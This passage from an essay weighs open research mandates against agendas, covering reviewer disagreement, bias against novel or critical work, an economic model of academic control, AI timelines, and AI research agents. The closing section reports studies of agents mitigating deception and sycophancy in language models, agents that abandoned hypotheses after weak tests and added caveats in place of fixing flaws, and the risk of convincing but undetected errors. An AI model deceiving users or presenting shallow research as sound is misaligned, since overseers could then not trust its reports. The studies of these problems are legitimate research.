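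In the Norwegian data, reliability was moderate, averaging between 0.50 and 0.65 across the funders. Reviewers' stable tendencies to be harsh or lenient explained only 3.1 per cent of the disagreement, so a funder could remove little of it by retraining or replacing the harshest and most lenient reviewers. About 24 per cent arose because some applications were harder to agree on than others, and 55 per cent remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to help only a little.

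Reviewers disagree less at some funders than at others. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals to a European Union scheme, each scored independently by three reviewers. The typical deviation was 5.4 points on a scale of 100, and in about 86 per cent of cases the three had no marked disagreement. This consistency is reassuring, but if most of the serious contenders score between 85 and 95, a deviation of five points can still change the ranking enough to decide who gets funded.

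Adding reviewers can reduce random error, which is why the second look in the invented example helped so much, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the reviewers share. Three assessors who learned what matters from the same seminar may agree perfectly and all be wrong. An employer who measured only their agreement would then wrongly think the selection was going very well.

### Are reviewers biased against new ideas?

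If reviewers share a bias against unfamiliar ideas, it would particularly harm an institute that gives researchers freedom because they might find neglected ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, looked for such a bias in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to evaluate 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease and randomly assigned 15 to each, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it.

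To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the roughly 21 million articles in PubMed. A proposal that combined a familiar hormone with a familiar disease would score low, and one that applied a method from an unrelated branch of medicine would score high.

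The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower with reviewers than the least novel, on a 10-point scale, after adjustment for the proposal's topic, its format and the applicant's record. A little novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

This is a large effect, but the evidence for it is less solid than the random assignment suggests. The estimate comes from only the 689 pairs for which Boudreau and colleagues had enough information. It also depends on the adjustments, because nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random. Without them, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Boudreau and colleagues argue that an omitted factor is unlikely to explain the penalty, because adding further controls tends to make it larger. They also concede that very novel research may be worth less on average. In that case the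 reviewers were right to mark it down, though a funder looking for a few exceptional results might still want to ignore the average.

The random assignment gives firmer support to another of their findings, that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones did, and Boudreau and colleagues calculate that relying only on the closest experts would have moved the average proposal by more than 30 places out of 150. They think experts notice more of the faults in work they know well.

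An institute that hires from many disciplines should worry that its panels will spot flaws more easily in some fields than in others. Suppose a panel of philosophers compares Marta, a virologist, with an equally able philosopher. They will notice more gaps in the philosopher's argument than in Marta's virology, so Marta may get the job for the wrong reason. If the panel includes one virologist, Marta may lose the job for an equally bad reason. Comparing candidates only within their own discipline would help, but an institute with three vacancies may have just one virologist among its applicants.

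A committee could also stop averaging its scores. Suppose three assessors give one candidate 9, 4 and 4, and another 6, 6 and 6. The second has the higher average, but the first may be the better choice if researchers given freedom produce either excellent work or nothing. Reserving a post or two for candidates whom one assessor admires greatly would help some unusual candidates, but it would also help assessors' friends and some people with unsound ideas. It therefore makes most sense where the employer can end the appointment after a trial.

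### Selecting for agreement

Insiders may also mistake agreement with themselves for good taste. Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp made a related charge in late 2021. They had written a paper criticising existential-risk research for lacking a rigorous and safe method. The paper focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the field's original and most influential approach, and argued that its moral assumptions shape its analysis of risk.

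In *Democratising Risk*, a forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that the published text was version 28 and that more than twenty people had reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical. She and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that criticising central figures in effective altruism would cost them or their institutions money. Others thanked the two privately but did not want their names connected with the argument. Cremer admitted she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified, but she thought a field in which people have such fears is unhealthy either way. She wanted the field to break up its large funders, pay for critical work and open its funding decisions to scrutiny.

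The funders who replied denied that they would punish anyone. The philosopher William MacAskill said it pained him to hear of the pressure, and offered to help find money for detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism. A grantmaker promised that the paper would not count against its authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another respondent said that whoever had warned the paper's authors about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and the head of another fund said it was interested in paying for critiques.

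Other readers blamed the paper itself for its reception. One thought it was poorly argued because it tried to cover too much, and that it left out the obvious replies to its criticisms. This reader agreed that it would be a terrible sign if people lost their careers for criticising the dominant view, but thought funders can rightly stop supporting people who keep making bad arguments, especially harmful ones. Several people objected strongly to giving funders that responsibility. When someone suggested that funders could judge the quality of a researcher's past work, another replied that quality is hard to separate from whether one agrees with the work.

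That last reply shows why selecting on taste is difficult. A selector has no settled results to consult, so she has to ask whether the candidate's questions seem important to her, and they are more likely to if he shares her assumptions. She can favour like-minded candidates without wishing to punish anybody, and the grantmakers' promises would not prevent this. The promises would also not reassure a young researcher who has already decided not to write the critical paper.

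In the invented example, suppose that half of the 100 applicants with good taste share the selectors' main assumptions and half don't. The screen passes 80 per cent of the first half and 40 per cent of the second. Overall it still passes 60 per cent, the same as the weaker screen, so nobody would notice the bias from that figure. But 40 of the 60 who pass, or two thirds, share the selectors' assumptions. After a second look with the same bias, the share rises to 32 out of 40, or four fifths. Repeated selection, which makes an open mandate worthwhile, can therefore also remove much of the variety that was supposed to justify the mandate.

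Cremer's account is one side of a dispute and does not show how often any of this happens. As counterexamples, the Future of Humanity Institute had Cremer herself among its scholars, and the Global Priorities Institute employed David Thorstad, whose papers challenged the case for reducing existential risk. But people who kept quiet or never applied would not appear among such examples.

An agenda does not remove the problem, because whoever writes it can leave out questions that embarrass them, but it does at least put the assumptions in writing, so a rejected candidate can dispute them. An institute with an open mandate could get some of the same benefit by asking each finalist to criticise one of the institute's best-known papers and having a knowledgeable outsider who disagrees with the institute mark the answers without seeing the names. The institute would still have to find and pay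 such outsiders, and sometimes hire someone its own staff had ranked below other candidates.

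## How the stage of a field and the time left change the choice

An employer who trusts her researchers' taste may still want to direct their work once it nears practical use. Economists usually defend free academic research by arguing that firms cannot keep the profits from basic discoveries. In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) assumed that firms can keep these profits and still found a reason to let scientists direct their own early research and have managers direct later research.

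### The academic-control model

In their model, a line of research has several stages, and all must succeed to yield a product worth *V*. At each stage a scientist can take the practical step, which succeeds with probability *p*, or do something else, which does not advance the line. Neither he nor his employer knows which he will prefer until he has studied the problem. He prefers the practical step with probability *α*.

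A university lets the scientist do what he likes. It pays him *R*, the least he would accept from any job, but he takes the practical step only a share *α* of the time. A firm's manager always orders the practical step. This goes against the scientist's wishes the other 1 − *α* of the time, and he then loses enjoyment worth *z*, so the firm has to pay him (1 − *α*)*z* more than the university does.

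If Π is the value of reaching the next stage, the firm expects *p*Π − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z* and the university expects *αp*Π − *R*. The difference is (1 − *α*)(*p*Π − *z*), so the manager should be in control when

*p*Π > *z*

The manager should take over once the expected value of the practical step exceeds what a scientist would need to be paid to take it against his will. Π grows from stage to stage because fewer chances to fail remain, so control should pass from scientist to manager once and never return. Aghion and colleagues show that this holds even if some stages are much harder than others.

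Their numerical case has eight stages and a prize of 100. Several scientists can work on a stage at once, each with a 10 per cent chance of success if he takes the practical step. Half the time, all the scientists at a stage prefer something else. *R* is 0 and *z* is 1, so free scientists cost nothing and managed ones cost 0.5 each. Working backwards from the last stage with their formulas gives these values:

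| Stage | Value of succeeding | Value of the stage under a manager | Value of the stage with free scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 80.8 | 50.0 |
| 7 | 80.8 | 62.6 | 40.4 |
| 6 | 62.6 | 45.6 | 31.3 |
| 5 | 45.6 | 30.1 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 30.1 | 16.6 | 15.1 |
| 3 | 16.6 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 8.3 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 0 | 2.1 |

At stage 8 the manager hires about 29 scientists, who together cost 14.5 and have a 95 per cent chance of success. The university can hire as many as it likes for nothing, but its scientists still fail whenever they all prefer other work. Free scientists do better before stage 4, and the manager does better from then on. With the handover at stage 4, the whole line has a 7.8 per cent chance of success and an expected value of 2.08.

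If a firm instead takes over as soon as it can make any profit, it does so at stage 2. Success at that stage is worth so little to the firm that it hires only about two people. They have a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, compared with 50 per cent for free scientists. The line's overall chance of success falls to 4.4 per cent and its expected value to 0.06.

The analysis so far assumes that the scientists' other work is worthless. Aghion and colleagues also consider the case in which it has a probability *p*ᵣ of opening *γ* new lines of research, each worth Π₀. The condition then becomes *p*Π > *z* + *p*ᵣ*γ*Π₀, so the manager should take over later. She would neglect these new lines because they are too far from a product to pay for themselves at a firm's wages. As suggestive support, the economists cite a study of 49 venture-backed firms, only one of which changed its core business between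 its first business plan and three years after going public. But firms with a bad first plan would seldom have gone public, so the study would have missed most of them. MIRI, which had no shareholders, changed its main focus several times.

The economists also examine an arrangement close to freedom within a fixed mission, in which a university offers a modest reward for taking the practical step. Scientists who only mildly dislike that step take it, and those who strongly dislike it carry on with their own work. In the early stages, this can be better than either full freedom or full control. Large rewards make less sense, because an employer who needs everyone to take the practical step can get that more cheaply by giving orders.

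A manager could also promise to leave her scientists alone, but in the model they have reason to doubt her, because she gains more from breaking the promise as the prize gets nearer. The AI companies that first offered alignment researchers freedom and later restricted publishing fit this pattern, though they had other reasons for the restrictions too.

### Research with nothing to sell

An institute that studies existential risk has no product to sell, but it can put a value on lowering the risk. If it values humanity's survival at many trillions of pounds, *p*Π exceeds any scientist's *z* even at the first stage, and the basic model implies that a manager should be in charge from the start.

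That conclusion overlooks the institute's fixed budget, since it cannot pay salaries out of the value of humanity's survival. Suppose £1 million pays for ten researchers who follow orders at £100,000 each, or 12.5 who choose their own work at £80,000. This is about the pay gap that Aghion and colleagues take from Stern's study of biologists. If every researcher who takes the useful step contributes equally, freedom produces more when free researchers take it more than 80 per cent of the time. That threshold no longer depends on the size of the prize, so it is the same at stage 1 as at stage 8. The pay gap alone therefore gives a nonprofit with a fixed budget no reason to change its policy as its field matures.

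Managers should still take control as a field matures, but because they become better judges of the next step, not because a prize is near. The basic model assumes the manager always knows which step is practical, which is often false in a pre-paradigmatic field. Suppose free researchers choose the useful step half the time, so 12.5 of them do as much useful work as 6.25 who always choose it. If the manager is also right half the time, her ten researchers do the useful work of only 5, and she should leave them alone. Once the field has agreed on what a solution would look like, she may be right 90 per cent of the time. The same ten then do the useful work of 9, so she should direct them.

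This version fits how AI governance work moved from an open mandate to an agenda. It also fits Berger's view that a detailed call for proposals made sense once AI safety no longer mainly lacked useful paradigms. By the same reasoning, MIRI probably fixed its six topics too early, when nobody could be confident that theory was the useful next step.

The model also assumes that everyone can see which stage a line of research has reached. A drug company learns from a failed trial that it has not finished stage 6. Alignment researchers have no such trial, so one may think she has reached stage 6 when a mistake at stage 2 has made all the later work useless. A director who overestimates how mature her field is will take control too soon.

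Different lines of research in one field can also be at very different stages. Marta's work on standards for screening DNA orders needs a specific draft by a set date, and a manager can sensibly hold her to it. Her research on when scientists in any field should keep a discovery secret has no agreed method or obvious user. An institute could manage the first closely and leave the second alone, even if Marta is doing both.

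### How long exploration takes to pay off

Even in a young field, exploration is worthwhile only if enough time remains to use the results. In a hypothetical example, work on an agenda is worth 1 unit a year. A researcher could instead explore for two years, producing nothing during that time, with a 20 per cent chance of finding a direction worth 4 units a year. If she doesn't find one, she returns to the agenda.

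After exploring, she produces on average 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 units a year. With *T* years left, following the agenda produces *T* units and exploring produces 1.6(*T* − 2), so exploring is better only if more than about 5.3 years remain. If exploring takes six months instead, it produces 1.6(*T* − 0.5) units and is better if more than about 1.3 years remain.

In general, if exploration takes *t* years and raises average output from 1 to *m*, it is worthwhile only if more than *tm*/(*m* − 1) years remain. Halving the exploration time halves this threshold. The threshold also depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance is 10 per cent instead of 20, two years of exploration are worthwhile only if more than 8.7 years remain. Nobody knows these odds for real research, so an institute can use the example to see which beliefs matter, but not to make the choice.

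One researcher's discovery can also help her colleagues. Suppose ten people work on the agenda and one of them leaves it to explore for two years. If she finds the better direction, all ten switch to it. The group loses only 2 units while she explores, and then gains an average of 6 units a year, so her exploration is worthwhile if more than about 2.3 years remain when she starts. A group with little time may therefore do best to let one or two people explore while the rest follow the agenda, provided that the rest can and will change direction, which the biologists Myers studied were very reluctant to do.

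### Fast and slow forecasts

People in the field disagree widely about how much time is left before AI transforms the world. At the fast end, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target rather than an independent forecast. Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) suggests that, if the recent trend continues, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks.

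At the slow end, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines it as AI that is better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Between these extremes, Metaculus users in July 2026 expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

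These dates refer to different events, but they show how much the choice depends on the forecast. March 2028 is about 16 months from late 2026. Two years of exploration would be useless by then, and six months would roughly break even. October 2032 is about six years away, just beyond the threshold for two years of exploration. By 2050, exploration would have produced nearly 50% more than the agenda. Three directors who agree about research taste could still choose different policies because they expect different dates.

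A director who is unsure how much time remains can average over the possibilities. Suppose she thinks three years and fifteen years are equally likely. The agenda produces 9 units on average, and two years of exploration produce 11.2. Exploring would be a mistake if only three years remained, but the fifteen-year case outweighs this because it leaves many more years to use a discovery. She may, however, care more about work in the short case, for instance because few other people will have had time to help. If each unit there counts for more than about four times as much as a unit in the long case, she should stay with the agenda.

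The deadline for research may also differ from the date a powerful AI system arrives, because a government may settle the relevant rules two years earlier, or researchers may still have useful work to do afterwards. For other risks, AI forecasts matter mainly if AI makes those risks larger or smaller. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1 per cent a year, the average wait would be a hundred years, which leaves plenty of time for exploration. But anyone trying to influence a treaty conference next spring would still have to finish their research by then.

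In 2020 a questioner asked Cotton-Barratt whether his Research Scholars Programme was meant for a horizon of about 5, 15, 40 or 100 years. He replied that it aimed mostly at the "next-generation", 40-year horizon, with the 15-year one "a significant secondary target". On the invented numbers, two years of exploration would produce 60.8 units over 40 years, compared with 40 from an agenda, and 20.8 over 15 years, compared with 15. Over five years it would produce 4.8, slightly less than the agenda. His choice of an open programme therefore suited the horizons he was aiming at.

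He was not predicting that AI would take 40 years, and someone who expects it sooner might still work for the longer horizon if other people are covering the shorter ones. A fast forecast would not have made the programme a mistake when it began, because the first scholars started in October 2018, more than nine years before OpenAI's target date. A new two-year programme for scholars who share OpenAI's expectations would be much harder to justify, unless its managers shortened the exploration or asked only a few scholars to do it.

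### AI research agents and the choice of questions

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could shorten exploration by running experiments that used to take people months. The scarce skill may then become deciding which experiments are worth running. Three studies or reports from 2026 are relevant, but none tests this directly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in language models to mitigate, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small models. Each test used about half an hour of training on one specialised chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks for each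 fault.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on average, while six researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

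The more relevant experiment compared 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well. Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need experienced researchers to guide them on problems like these. However, people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, so the agents were choosing only a method. The agents also stayed close to published work. When the fault was telling users what they want to hear, 98 per cent of their proposals used one known technique.

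In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that another model rated novel enough. The winning methods became more novel than the human ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate test of conversational behaviour, the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on the other. Agents can therefore produce unusual ideas when required to, but those ideas may not be better.

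The agents did much worse when there was no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

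The agents' first hypotheses resembled the human researchers' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with an OpenAI model had similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also supplied the questions, so the failures concern the judgement needed to pursue a question, and choosing one is a different part of research taste.

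In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that "People still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was running more experiments per researcher than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. A researcher's bad choice of direction could therefore waste more experiments.

Newer figures show agents improving quickly at defined tasks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated that they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still struggled with research judgement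 and planning experiments.

OpenAI's staff mostly thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Researchers working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind two recent models. Some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was better at judging which ideas deserved attention but was not at all sure this would last. People have a reason to rate their own judgement highly, so such doubts are stronger evidence than the general agreement.

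One can also argue that good questions are plentiful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. For a laboratory in this position, agents first relieve a shortage of labour. But the laboratory still has to work out which of these directions matter, and Wentworth complained that alignment researchers found the wrong problems exciting.

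The evidence suggests that agents make some research choices less important and others more important. Where a benchmark exists, a researcher needs less skill to pick a method, because agents can try 150 in two days, but she still has to decide what the benchmark should measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work on when a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. Such faults are often the neglected problems that defenders of the open mandate hope free researchers will find.

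People will also need to check the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that agents could produce convincing research with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work. Such unnoticed errors are most likely on tasks that call for judgement and have no clear test of success. A director who used agents to explore ten times as many questions might get ten times as many plausible answers without being any better able to tell which are true.

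The choice between exploration and an agenda depends largely on which work the agents speed up. If they cut exploration from two years to six months, exploration in the invented example pays off when more than 1.3 years remain, rather than 5.3. If they instead double the output of the agenda, which consists of defined tasks, and don't speed up exploration or the new direction, the agenda produces 2 units a year and the new direction still produces 4. Two years of exploration then pay off only if more than 12 years remain. The agents that Chen and colleagues and Kirgis and colleagues tested were closer to the second case. Progress in AI could therefore shorten the time left and, for a while, make it more attractive to spend that time on problems researchers already know how to measure.

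Agents also cost enough to change who decides what to research. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. An institute might save a few tens of thousands of dollars by offering freedom instead of higher pay, but that hardly matters next to the cost of agents. An institute paying that much will probably want a say in which questions the agents work on, however much it trusts its researchers' taste.
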